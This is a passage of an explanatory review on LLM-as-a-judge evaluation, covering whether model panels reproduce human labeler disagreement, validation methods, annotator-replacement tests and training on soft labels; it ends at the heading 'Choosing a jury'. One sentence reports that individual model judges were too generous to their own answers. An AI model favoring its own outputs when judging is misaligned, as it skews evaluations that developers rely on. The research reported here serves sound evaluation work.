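Models can predict disagreement better with access to people's reasons for their labels. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave language models a few labelers' explanations for inference items, and the models' label distributions came closer to those of large groups of people. This is one of the more encouraging results, but the method still requires people to read every item and write explanations, so it can reduce the number of labelers but not replace them.

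The models in Ni and colleagues' experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may predict disagreement better. The legal study by Zheng and colleagues offers some support, since all ten models chose "Hard to Say" more often where people disagreed. The models also had more trouble with the questions that people found hard. The five questions people agreed on most were also the five on which models agreed most with people.

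That second pattern would partly arise even if the models were insensitive to disagreement. When three people split two to one, no answer can match more than two of them, so a model's agreement with people has to fall on divided questions. The hesitation is better evidence, but it doesn't show a developer what percentage of people would choose each answer. For most of the ten models, the most common mismatch was choosing "Hard to Say" where a person took a side, but for three of the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, it was taking the opposite side from the person.

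Other recent evidence is also mixed. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) says earlier work found that distributions from models partly match human disagreement, and that the match varies by model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found that 13 models disagreed with one another more on political texts that also divided human coders, but this signal comes from several models rather than one.

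A better test of current models would have them predict the percentage split of votes on new pairs of chatbot answers, each with 50 or more human votes. With that many votes, chance would affect the measured splits much less, so a low correlation would clearly be due to the model's poor predictions. Using new pairs would also ensure that no model had seen the votes in its training data.

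## Does a panel of model judges bring the disagreement back?

A single model is poor at predicting how people will split, so a developer might have several models vote instead. Ten judges could compare the two coffee answers, and the developer could store their votes as a label distribution. Models from different companies, or one model with different prompts or personas, might disagree for some of the same reasons people do. For this to work, the judges would have to disagree about as much as people do, and about the same items.

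### Why adding judges helps so little

Averaging votes cancels out mistakes only if the judges make different ones. If each of k votes has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' votes is ρ, the variance of the average vote is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

As the panel grows, the variance of its average vote shrinks toward zero if the votes are independent (ρ = 0), but never falls below ρσ² if they are correlated. The average of k correlated votes has the same variance as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes.

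*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* provides a realistic value for ρ. Nine judges from seven model families labeled 1,000 MNLI items from ChaosNLI, where every item has 100 human labels. A vote counted as an error if it differed from the human majority label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives the following:

| Judges | Variance if independent | Variance at ρ = 0.391 | Equivalent independent votes |
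|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 33% | 59% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 32 | 3% | 41% | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 39% | 2.6 |

Some of this correlation comes from the items, since a confusing sentence can mislead judges that have nothing else in common. It can mislead people too, so their votes are also correlated. By the same formula, ten randomly drawn people provide the equivalent of only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three ChaosNLI tasks, while the nine judges provide 2.2 to 2.5.

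Changing the set-up barely helped. Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels or raising the temperature left the MNLI figure at about 2.2, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine judges rejected the human majority label, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent. Many of these errors were probably defensible, since 36 of the 51 items were in the third of the sample that divided people most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But a developer who saw only the panel's votes would conclude that the most popular human label had no support.

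### How many people is a panel worth?

A panel that is good at finding the majority label may be bad at estimating how human labelers split. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) therefore compared panels with the full distribution of human labels and asked how many randomly drawn people would estimate that distribution equally well.

Suppose a share h₁ of people choose the first label, h₂ the second, and so on. One random person's vote is 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the others. The vote for label l has variance hₗ(1 − hₗ), so the expected squared distance between this person's vote and the true shares is

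Σ hₗ(1 − hₗ) = 1 − Σ hₗ²

Averaging the votes of m independent people divides the expected squared error of a single vote by m. If J is the average of 1 − Σ hₗ² over all items, the expected squared error of m people's averaged votes is J/m. A panel with average squared error E is therefore as accurate as J/E people.

On the coffee pair, with a true split of 70–30, J is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42. If all the judges choose A, the majority label, the panel's error is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18, and the panel is worth 0.42/0.18 = 2.3 people. A panel can therefore be worth more than two people even when its judges show no disagreement.

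Li and colleagues had 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, label 1,000 items from each ChaosNLI task. They then estimated the ceiling for an unlimited panel of similar models:

| Task | 32 judges are worth | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.3 people | 2.4 people |
| SNLI | 3.8 people | 4.0 people |
| αNLI | 3.4 people | 3.7 people |

Doubling the panel from 32 to 64 judges would add the equivalent of at most 0.12 human labelers. Doubling the number of human labelers halves the expected error, no matter how many there are to begin with. On MNLI, ten random people would have less than a quarter of the 32 judges' error.

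These figures depend on the task and the sample, so they don't show how many people a panel of models is worth in general. On 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a somewhat different panel of 32 judges was worth only 1.5 people. The ceilings also hold only if additional judges resemble the current ones. A panel that included a new kind of model with different errors could exceed them.

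### More variety can mean more error

The more varied of two panels can have the larger error when its judges' votes are averaged, so variety alone is not enough to choose a panel. Li and colleagues measured variety using the participation ratio, k / (1 + (k − 1)q), where q is the average *squared* correlation between the judges' deviations from the human shares. The error of the averaged votes depends on the plain correlations instead.

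Suppose people split evenly on every item, and two panels have four judges each. In the first panel, judges 1 and 2 always agree, judges 3 and 4 always agree, and the two pairs' verdicts are unrelated. In the second, the verdicts of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5.

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared correlation | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Participation ratio | 2.00 | 2.29 |
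| Average correlation | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The second panel is 14% more varied than the first, but its error is 25% larger. Squaring the correlations gives extra weight to the identical judges in the first panel. When the votes are averaged, the lack of correlation between that panel's pairs reduces the error by more than the identical judges increase it.

A judge can also add variety to a panel simply because its judgments are further from people's than the other judges' are. On αNLI, more varied panels of a given size were only slightly more likely to be closer to the human distribution, with rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.42 at the sizes Li and colleagues highlight. The correlations rose to at least 0.94 after they adjusted for how far each member's judgments were from people's. On MNLI, variety predicted closeness to the human distribution well without this adjustment.

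Choosing members carefully still helped more than adding them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges for each task, then replaced one or two of them. When the replacements were chosen to add variety and also raise majority-vote accuracy, the number of people each panel was worth rose by 11% to 33%. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the new ones ranked between 15th and 32nd, so the gain came from removing strong judges that duplicated one another. On MNLI, five chosen judges were worth about 2.5 people, slightly more than all 32 together.

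This is useful for a developer who already pays for a panel, but even the best of these small panels was worth only about 3.5 people. Li and colleagues also chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items. Choosing members this way also requires human labels, the expense the panel was supposed to avoid.

### Do judges divide over the same items as people?

Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, gave models the same inference instructions as human labelers. They got varied responses by changing the generation settings, using different sizes of model from one family, and pooling different models. Ensembles could produce label distributions similar to people's, but they also showed idiosyncratic judgments and patterns of disagreement.

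The two findings are compatible because overall similarity can hide differences between items. Suppose ten people split 5–5 between answers A and B on one pair and choose A 10–0 on another, while ten judges do the reverse. Both groups cast 15 votes for A and 5 for B, but a developer who used the judges' votes to find the pair that people disagree on would pick the wrong one.

The nine-judge panel did somewhat better than this extreme case. The entropy of its votes correlated at 0.30 with the entropy of the human votes, so its splits contain some information about where people disagree. But the panel was least accurate on the items people disagreed about most, where the split matters most. About 35% of its votes would have had to change to match the human shares on the third of items with the most human disagreement, compared with about 19% on the third with the least.

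Kulmizev and colleagues also found that the models' explanations were longer than people's but much less varied in style. The reasons behind them may still differ, but the uniform style makes a panel a doubtful substitute for human labelers when a developer wants to learn how different people think about an item.

Model judges can also agree with each other about as much as human raters do, even when what they agree about is different from what the humans agree about. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores.

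| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The judges came close to people on task quality, which has requirements a rater can check. On the other two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed with people much less. The judges seem to share a standard that differs from the human one.

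Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the judges' scores and measured how well they matched the average of two raters, using the third rater for comparison. On task quality, two judges were enough to beat the third rater. On the subjective criteria, extrapolating from the five judges suggests that even an unlimited panel would fall slightly short of the third rater. On linguistic acceptability, the panel's correlation would be about 0.40 (converted from the angles they report), compared with 0.43 for the third rater and 0.25 for a single judge.

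### Personas and further training

A developer could try to make judges disagree more like people by assigning them personas, such as a 60-year-old nurse. AlpacaFarm showed that varying the prompts and models of simulated labelers can increase disagreement, but a persona is useful only if it changes the right votes. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), persona prompts gave the least consistent results of the prompting methods and were often the worst. They sometimes shifted predictions in the wrong direction and worked poorly for some of the groups they were meant to represent, such as people over 50. Xu and Jurgens also warn that simulated labelers are very sensitive to the prompt and model, and can amplify stereotypes.

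*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) cites similarly mixed or negative results, along with a 2025 finding that models describe the distribution of opinions more accurately than they reproduce it through role-play. This fits Ni and colleagues' result that asking a model for percentages works better than sampling its votes. A developer who wants to know how a group would split should probably ask the model for the percentages before building a panel of simulated members.

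Training can make judges' scores more varied without bringing them much closer to human scores. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three open models on human scores and preferences for answers to health questions. The standard deviation of the models' scores rose from about a third of the human figure to slightly above it, but their average correlation with the human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. A judge that gave nearly every answer a 3 or a 4 before training might use the whole scale from 1 to 5 afterward, but its highest and lowest scores would mostly go to different answers than people's would.

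The researchers also split the change in each judge's scores into parts, measured by squared distance. At most 3.5% of the change was toward the human scores. The rest exaggerated the judge's existing preferences or moved scores in ways unrelated to people's. A developer who checked only whether the scores were as spread out as people's would think that training had solved the problem.

Adding human-scored examples to one trained model's prompt worked better, but the model's correlation with people still reached only 0.18. The health dataset has one merged human score per answer, so it can't be used to measure how well one person's scores would have matched another's. Low correlations on that dataset may partly reflect noisy human scores.

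### What panels are still good for

Panels of model judges were originally proposed to give a better single verdict, not to recover disagreement. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three question-answering datasets, chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87 for the panel and 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. At the prices of the time, GPT-4 cost seven to eight times as much as the panel.

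Part of the panel's lead came from a poor prompt for GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement on the first dataset from 0.63 to 0.73. Haiku alone did nearly as well as the panel on that dataset and slightly better on the third. In the newer nine-judge study, the best single judge roughly matched the panel on MNLI and beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points on the other two ChaosNLI tasks.

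But a developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best, and the best judge can change with the task. Without those labels, a panel is a reasonable hedge. It also reduces the influence of any one judge's favoritism. Verga and colleagues found that individual judges tended to be too generous to their own answers, and that the panel's scoring errors varied less across the models being scored than any individual judge's did.

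For tasks with one right answer, a developer can improve on majority voting by accounting for the errors that judges share. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does this by estimating how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. Methods that assume judges err independently, such as Dawid and Skene's, can treat a shared error as strong evidence for the wrong label. The new method did better than these on three tasks, including toxicity. It still estimates a single true label, so it makes the verdict more accurate but doesn't recover the disagreement among human labelers.

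A panel can also help a developer decide which items people should look at. In the study of political texts by Nakamura and colleagues, two randomly chosen models disagreed roughly 8% of the time on texts where three human coders agreed, and roughly 25% of the time on texts where the coders split. Reviewing the texts the models disagree on therefore finds unclear ones more efficiently than reviewing texts at random. This review can also expose unclear instructions. When the researchers rewrote the guidelines for one task, agreement among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

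For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting the share that fits a category as a range instead of forcing each text into a category. If 300 of 1,000 texts clearly fit a category and another 100 are ambiguous, the share that fits is between 30% and 40%. The models' disagreement gives a first estimate of how many texts are ambiguous. People then check a random sample to correct that estimate, because models can agree on a text that people disagree about.

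## Why can a judge agree well with people and still lose their disagreement?

Before relying on a judge or a panel, a developer should compare its labels with people's. Researchers call this check validation. It usually produces one agreement score, and developers treat a high score as a reason to stop paying labelers. The imaginary judge that always named the majority label would score 100%, although its verdicts never showed a split. The procedure normally goes like this:

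1. The developer draws a sample of items and writes instructions with a fixed list of options, such as "safe" and "unsafe".
2. Several people each pick one option for every item.
3. The developer merges their ratings into one label per item, usually the majority or the median.
4. The judge picks an option for the same items.
5. The developer calculates how often the judge's labels match the merged ones.

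Many developers correct the result of step 5 for lucky matches, for example with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of labels that match, and c is the share that would match by chance. A judge that matches 80% of the merged labels, where chance would give 50%, has a kappa of 0.6.

Disagreement is lost at three steps. In step 2, a labeler who finds both options reasonable can record only one of them. Step 3 merges the labels, which removes the differences between labelers. Step 5 removes the differences between items by averaging clear and divided items together. Kappa doesn't recover any of this because it is calculated from the same merged labels. A developer could skip step 3 and compare whole label distributions, but these would still lack whatever the labelers couldn't record in step 2.

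### What a forced choice hides

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which more than one rating is reasonable. It compares forced choices, where the rater must pick exactly one option, with response sets, where the rater marks every reasonable option. With the options "safe" and "unsafe", a rater can give three response sets (safe, unsafe, or both) but only two forced choices.

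They describe a forced-choice vote as the result of real differences between raters, slips, and forced picks. Suppose 100 people judge whether the short, upbeat answer about coffee is safe advice.

1. **Real differences.** On a careful reading, 50 people would accept only "safe" and 10 only "unsafe". The other 40 would accept both, because the answer suits healthy users but not those with high blood pressure.
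2. **Slips.** Ten of those 40 forget about blood pressure and now accept only "safe". This leaves 60 for "safe", 10 for "unsafe" and 30 for both.
3. **Forced picks.** The 30 who accept both have to choose. Ten pick "safe" and 20 pick "unsafe", so the final vote is 70–30.

The full model appears in an earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). In its notation, the vote on an item is

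O = F × E × θ

where θ lists the shares of people who hold each response set on a careful reading. E is a table of the chances that a slip turns one set into another, and F is a table of the chances that someone with a given set picks each option. The model assumes that all raters have the same chances of slipping and the same picking habits. That is doubtful, given the stable habits of VariErr's labelers, but the model is still useful for showing what a vote can't reveal.

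Even without slips, very different opinions can produce the same vote:

| Only "safe" | Only "unsafe" | Both reasonable | How those who accept both pick | Forced-choice vote | Accept "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 0 | – | 70–30 | 30 |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 30 "safe", 30 "unsafe" | 70–30 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 "safe", 30 "unsafe" | 70–30 | 100 |

The developer can't tell these cases apart from the vote alone. If a share s of raters accepts only "safe", a share b accepts both options, and those who accept both pick "safe" with probability f, then the share voting "safe" is s + f × b. The developer knows only that this total is 0.7, which isn't enough to determine s, b and f. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many combinations of opinions fit the same vote whenever raters can hold more response sets than there are options.

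The difference matters if, for example, the developer wants to hold back any answer that at least half of people could reasonably call unsafe. The developer should then release the answer about coffee in the first case but not in the other two. Suppose the third case is true and the developer must choose between two judges. Judge X finds both labels reasonable, as everyone does, but picks "unsafe" when it has to choose. Judge Y finds only "safe" reasonable. Standard validation favors Y because its label matches the majority, but only X would have held the answer back, as the developer wanted.

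### How much worse is the chosen judge?

Guerdan and colleagues tested this with nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or a comment toxic. They measured how well the judges did later jobs, such as filtering answers (as in the coffee example) or estimating what share of an assistant's answers have some property. The judges that standard validation selected did up to 31% worse on these jobs than those selected using response sets.

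The 31% is a worst case, and it depends on an assumption about the human raters. The datasets contained only forced choices, so they did not show which raters would have accepted both options. The researchers therefore tried a range of values for the chance that someone who picked the negative option, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one. They took this range from the judges, which had also answered in a format that let them choose both options. In the earlier version, with eight judges, the chance ranged from about 0.10 to 0.53 across judges for the fluency of summaries.

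The comparison also favors response sets because the researchers defined success in both jobs by the share of people who would accept each option. A developer who only wants to know which label most people would pick may lose nothing by using forced choices. Some ordinary measures also performed fairly well. The best one, which compares whole distributions, came close to the response-set measure until the assumed chance reached 0.2 to 0.3.

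The choice of measure can still have large effects. For the fluency of summaries, a different way of comparing distributions ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet best estimated how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points. On the inference dataset SNLI, however, the same judge ranked first under both a standard measure and the measure of how well it did the later job.

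Fixing the problem may take little extra labeling. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a clearly defined "maybe" option for raters who find both answers reasonable. If a developer already has forced choices, collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items worked almost as well in their simulations as having response sets for every item. Marking every reasonable option may take raters more effort, though, and a rater who marks both doesn't explain why. The rater may think the answer depends on the user's health, or may have been unable to decide.

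### Why judges seem to beat people on contested items

Merging labels also makes judges look better than people. Researchers often compare how well a judge agrees with the merged label to how well two raters agree with each other. Merging cancels out some of the raters' individual quirks, so the judge has an easier target to match than the raters do.

Suppose each person's rating is the sum of a view that everyone shares and a personal deviation, and that the two have equal variance across items. Two people's ratings then have a correlation of 0.50, while one person's ratings have a correlation of 0.65 with the average of six other people's. A judge that deviates from the shared view as much as a person does would therefore seem to beat people by 0.15 if it were compared with that average while people were compared with each other.

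He and colleagues correct for this by using a held-out human. They leave out one rater, measure how well that person's scores agree with the median of the other raters' scores, repeat this for every rater, and pool the results. The table covers 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes on changes to code. Six people and GPT-4 rated how well each message explained the reason for the change, from 0 to 4. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

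| Messages | Share of all messages | GPT-4 and the merged label | Between people | Held-out person and the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All six gave the same score | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scores one point apart | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Scores two or more points apart | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 scores higher than people in the usual comparison, both overall (0.75 to 0.69) and by much more on the contested messages (0.63 to 0.40). When it is compared with the held-out person, it is slightly behind overall, and its lead on contested messages shrinks to 0.06, which isn't statistically significant. It is far behind on the messages that all six people scored identically, which should be the easiest for a good judge. Part of that gap may come from the measure, since alpha tends to be low when nearly all items have the same score.

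Using a held-out human doesn't correct for the selection problem already seen with GPT-4 Turbo and the code summaries. Choosing items on which the raters disagreed concentrates many of their mistakes in the chosen set, while the judge's mistakes stay spread over the whole dataset.

For the commit messages, He and colleagues used three of the six raters to determine which messages were contested and only the other three to evaluate GPT-4. Its lead fell to 0.03. The code summaries had too few raters for this split, so a person took the judge's place instead. That person's lead over the human baseline was 0.48 for Java summaries and 0.39 for Python, larger than GPT-4 Turbo's 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

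One result still slightly favors GPT-4, whose agreement with individual raters on the contested commit messages was about 0.07 higher than the raters' agreement with one another. This comparison doesn't use a merged label, but it also doesn't use a separate group of raters to choose the messages, so selection could explain the result too.

A fair baseline makes the agreement score easier to interpret, but the score still doesn't measure whether a judge preserves disagreement. If three people give a message 0 and three give it 4, the median is 2. A judge that gives the message a 2 matches the merged label perfectly, although all six people would find that score wrong.

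He and colleagues also propose a summary score that compares the judge with each person's rating instead of the median. Each item's weight falls as people disagree more, and reaches zero when their ratings are as far apart as random scores would be. The contested half of the commit messages gets only 17% of the weight. This weighting makes sense for testing whether a judge recognizes what people agree on, but a judge could ignore every disagreement and its score would drop only a little. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for clear and contested items and keeping human review for the contested ones.

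### Which people does the judge agree with?

An agreement score also depends on whom the developer hired. Jha examined 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs, and their labels differed on 23.6% when ties were counted. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases, but the ranking of its six models was the same with either group's labels.

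Two votes per group are too few to show that the 9.2% reflects a difference of opinion between experts and crowdworkers. Suppose the two groups have identical opinions, with 80% of each preferring the same answer in every pair. Among pairs where the two experts agree with each other and the two crowdworkers do too, the groups would still choose opposite answers about 11% of the time by chance. The experts also disagreed with each other on half of all the pairs. The result does show that a developer who hires a different small group of people can get the opposite label for a pair on which the first group agreed.

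How good a judge looks also depends on which group it is compared with. Jha's three judges agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by a few percentage points. This might mean that the judges share the crowdworkers' taste, but the crowdworkers could also have been more consistent with one another than the experts were, which would make their majority label easier to match.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found a much larger difference, which chance can't explain. The data came from SummEval, in which 16 systems each summarized 100 news articles, giving 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The judge was the open model Qwen2.5 32B. The table shows correlations averaged over the four qualities.

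| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.55 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.04 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.04 |
| One expert and the other experts | 0.76 |
| One crowdworker and the other crowdworkers | 0.62 |

A developer would report that the judge was moderately good if they had only the experts' ratings, but useless if they had only the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker agreed well with the other four, so they weren't rating at random. A better judge wouldn't have matched their ratings, because across six models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55 while the correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

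But the crowdworkers' ratings may not express a view of the summaries worth preserving. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', which is what random ratings would give. The source article explained 11% to 16% of the crowdworkers' variation, so they may have responded partly to the article and hardly at all to how well a system had summarized it. Their consistency may therefore reflect a shared misunderstanding of the task.

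The two groups also followed different procedures. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, which probably raised their agreement, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. Narayanan therefore can't tell whether expertise, the procedure or something else caused the difference. A developer who averaged all eight ratings into one label wouldn't see the difference.

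### The case for replacing labelers

The studies so far mostly warn against trusting agreement scores. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, make a careful case for replacing people anyway, provided that the judge passes a test. They point out that a score by itself doesn't tell a developer whether a judge is good enough. The useful comparison is with hiring another person, who costs more, gets tired and sometimes misreads the guidelines. Their test works as follows:

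1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The developer sets one person aside and scores how well that person's label for each item matches the labels of the remaining people. The developer then scores the judge's label in the same way.
3. The developer calculates ρ_judge, the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does. The share on which the person does at least as well as the judge is ρ_person.
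4. A statistical test checks whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
5. The developer repeats this for each person and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets with four prompting techniques. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one technique. This count is lenient because the models had many chances to pass on each dataset. The result also seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that the original studies' best judges fell short of a held-out human overall. But the tasks differed, and the allowance ε lets a judge pass even if it is slightly worse than a person.

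This test makes sense for a developer who will use one label per item. If a cheap judge finds the common answer as reliably as another labeler would, the developer has little reason to hire the labeler. But the test doesn't measure whether a judge preserves disagreement, and can favor judges that remove it.

Suppose ten people split 7–3 on every pair of answers, and each of them is in the minority on 30% of the pairs. A judge that always gives the majority label matches the others at least as well as the person set aside does, and better whenever that person dissents. Its ρ_judge is 1 and ρ_person is 0.7, so with enough pairs it beats all ten people. A judge that picks the minority's answer 30% of the time, as people do, beats the person on 21% of pairs and loses on 21%. Both shares are then 0.79, so it can pass only because of the allowance. The judge that never gives the minority label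 therefore scores higher on the test than the one that varies as people do. Calderon and colleagues recognize that minority opinions matter in subjective tasks and propose a modified test for them in an appendix.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, acknowledge this limit in *ALTRA-TEST*, which presents a newer test. They write that people use labels either to find what labelers agree on or to study how they differ, and their test serves the first purpose. It doesn't require the same people to label every item, so it can be used on many crowdsourced datasets. It repeatedly draws a few human labels per item (three, for example), replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. If the people's chance-corrected agreement is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so disagreement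 may rise to 0.66 and agreement may fall to 0.34.

The test has no corresponding limit on how much agreement may rise. On a 7–3 vote, two randomly chosen people agree 53% of the time, but a judge that picks the majority label agrees with a random person 70% of the time. Replacing one member of a three-person panel with that judge raises the average agreement between members from 53% to 64%, before any correction for chance. Omar and colleagues report that many of the judges that passed did raise agreement. They consider this an advantage over the Statistical Turing Test, which fails a judge that makes agreement too high. Failing such a judge would be reasonable for someone who wants to keep disagreement, but a judge with the right overall level of agreement could still disagree with people about the wrong items.

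Judges passed this test less often than the earlier results might suggest. Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). With each judge's best prompting technique, they passed in 95 (47%). Success depended mainly on the dataset, so a judge that passes on one task may fail on another. The researchers advise against using the test on the most divided tasks, where human agreement is below 0.2, because there may be no shared answer for the judge to preserve.

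They acknowledge that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of labelers. They suggest running the test separately within each group if the developer knows which group each label came from. A judge that matched SummEval's experts but not its crowdworkers would then pass only for the experts, and the developer would at least know whose judgments it could replace. But the test requires at least three labels per item from each group, and MultiPref, one of the few preference datasets that identify experts and crowdworkers, has only two from each.

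## How can models learn from disagreement instead of a majority label?

A judge that passes these tests still gives one label per item. A developer who wants a model to reflect disagreement has to keep the labelers' separate votes and train on them. The developer can train a classifier on the share of votes each label received, or train it to predict each labeler's vote. For reward models, the developer can also replace the single score with a distribution of scores. These approaches need different data and lose different information.

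### Training on soft labels

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label. During training, it pays a penalty that depends on how far these probabilities are from the target. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the target value for label i, qᵢ is the model's probability for it, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the target is a majority label, pᵢ is 1 for that label and 0 for the others. If the target is a soft label, pᵢ is the share of labelers who chose label i.

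Suppose 60 of 100 people call a comment offensive and 40 call it harmless. Here are the losses for two predictions:

| Model's probabilities | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 99% offensive, 1% harmless | −ln 0.99 = 0.01 | −0.6 ln 0.99 − 0.4 ln 0.01 = 1.85 |
| 60% offensive, 40% harmless | −ln 0.6 = 0.51 | −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67 |

With the majority label, the confident prediction has a much lower loss than the accurate one, and the loss keeps falling as the model's confidence approaches 100%. The confident prediction's loss under the soft label is nearly three times that of the accurate one, because it gives almost no probability to the label that 40 people chose. This loss reaches its minimum, 0.67, only when the model predicts the true split.

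With repeated labeling, the developer adds each item to the training data once per vote instead of calculating the shares. This comment then appears 60 times labeled offensive and 40 times labeled harmless. The average loss over these copies equals the loss against the soft label, but training can still turn out differently because the model processes the votes one at a time.

A soft label from a few people is an imprecise training target. Li and colleagues, who trained judges to state probabilities, give the variance of a share estimated from m random labelers as p(1 − p)/m. For the 60–40 comment, the standard deviation is 22 percentage points with five labelers and 5 points with 100. These errors go in both directions, so they partly cancel out over many similar items. A model that memorizes individual items would also learn the errors.

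Soft labels also discard the labelers' identities. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that a developer who has to act on a disagreement usually needs to know more than how many people disagree. A moderator might decide differently about a comment that splits labelers 60–40 if the 40 percent are the people it targets.

### Predicting each labeler's vote

Majority labels can hide patterns that are clear in one person's labels. Suppose two posts contain the same insult, and a different group of people labels each one. The majority may call one post hateful and the other harmless, even though every labeler applied a consistent standard. A model trained on the majority labels then learns from contradictory examples.

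Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a model with a separate output for each labeler. The outputs share a language model that turns the text into numbers, and each output predicts one person's label from those numbers. In training, an item counts only toward the outputs of the people who labeled it. To get a single label, the developer takes a majority vote of the predicted labels, but the separate predictions remain available.

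They tested this on 27,665 posts from Gab, which 18 people had labeled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. On the F1 score, which combines a classifier's false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100, the model with separate outputs scored 59.5 at predicting the majority label, while an ordinary model trained on majority labels scored 57.3. Training a separate model for each person worked worst, at 53.5, because some people had labeled too few posts. Training those models took seven times as long as training the model with separate outputs, which needed only two minutes more than the ordinary one.

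The spread of the predicted votes predicted where people disagreed better than the ordinary model's confidence did. But Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a single-output model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and it did about as well as the spread did, with a correlation of 0.47. A developer who only wants to find contested items therefore doesn't need an output for each labeler, though separate outputs are useful for finding out who would disagree.

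Models with a separate output for each labeler need enough examples from each one. On a set of Reddit comments with 82 labelers, such a model beat the ordinary one on only two of six emotions. Some labelers had never used a particular emotion label in the training data, so their outputs had no examples of that emotion to learn from. With only the 53 people who had supplied more than 1,000 labels, the model did better on four of the six, though by small margins. Later models reduce this problem by describing each labeler with a short list of learned numbers instead of a separate output. According to Xu and Jurgens, this approach scales to thousands of people with few labels each. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups labelers who tend to agree and models each group. It reports better results than both majority labels and individual models, while using fewer resources. But a labeler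 who agrees with nobody doesn't fit well into any group.

### Choosing a jury

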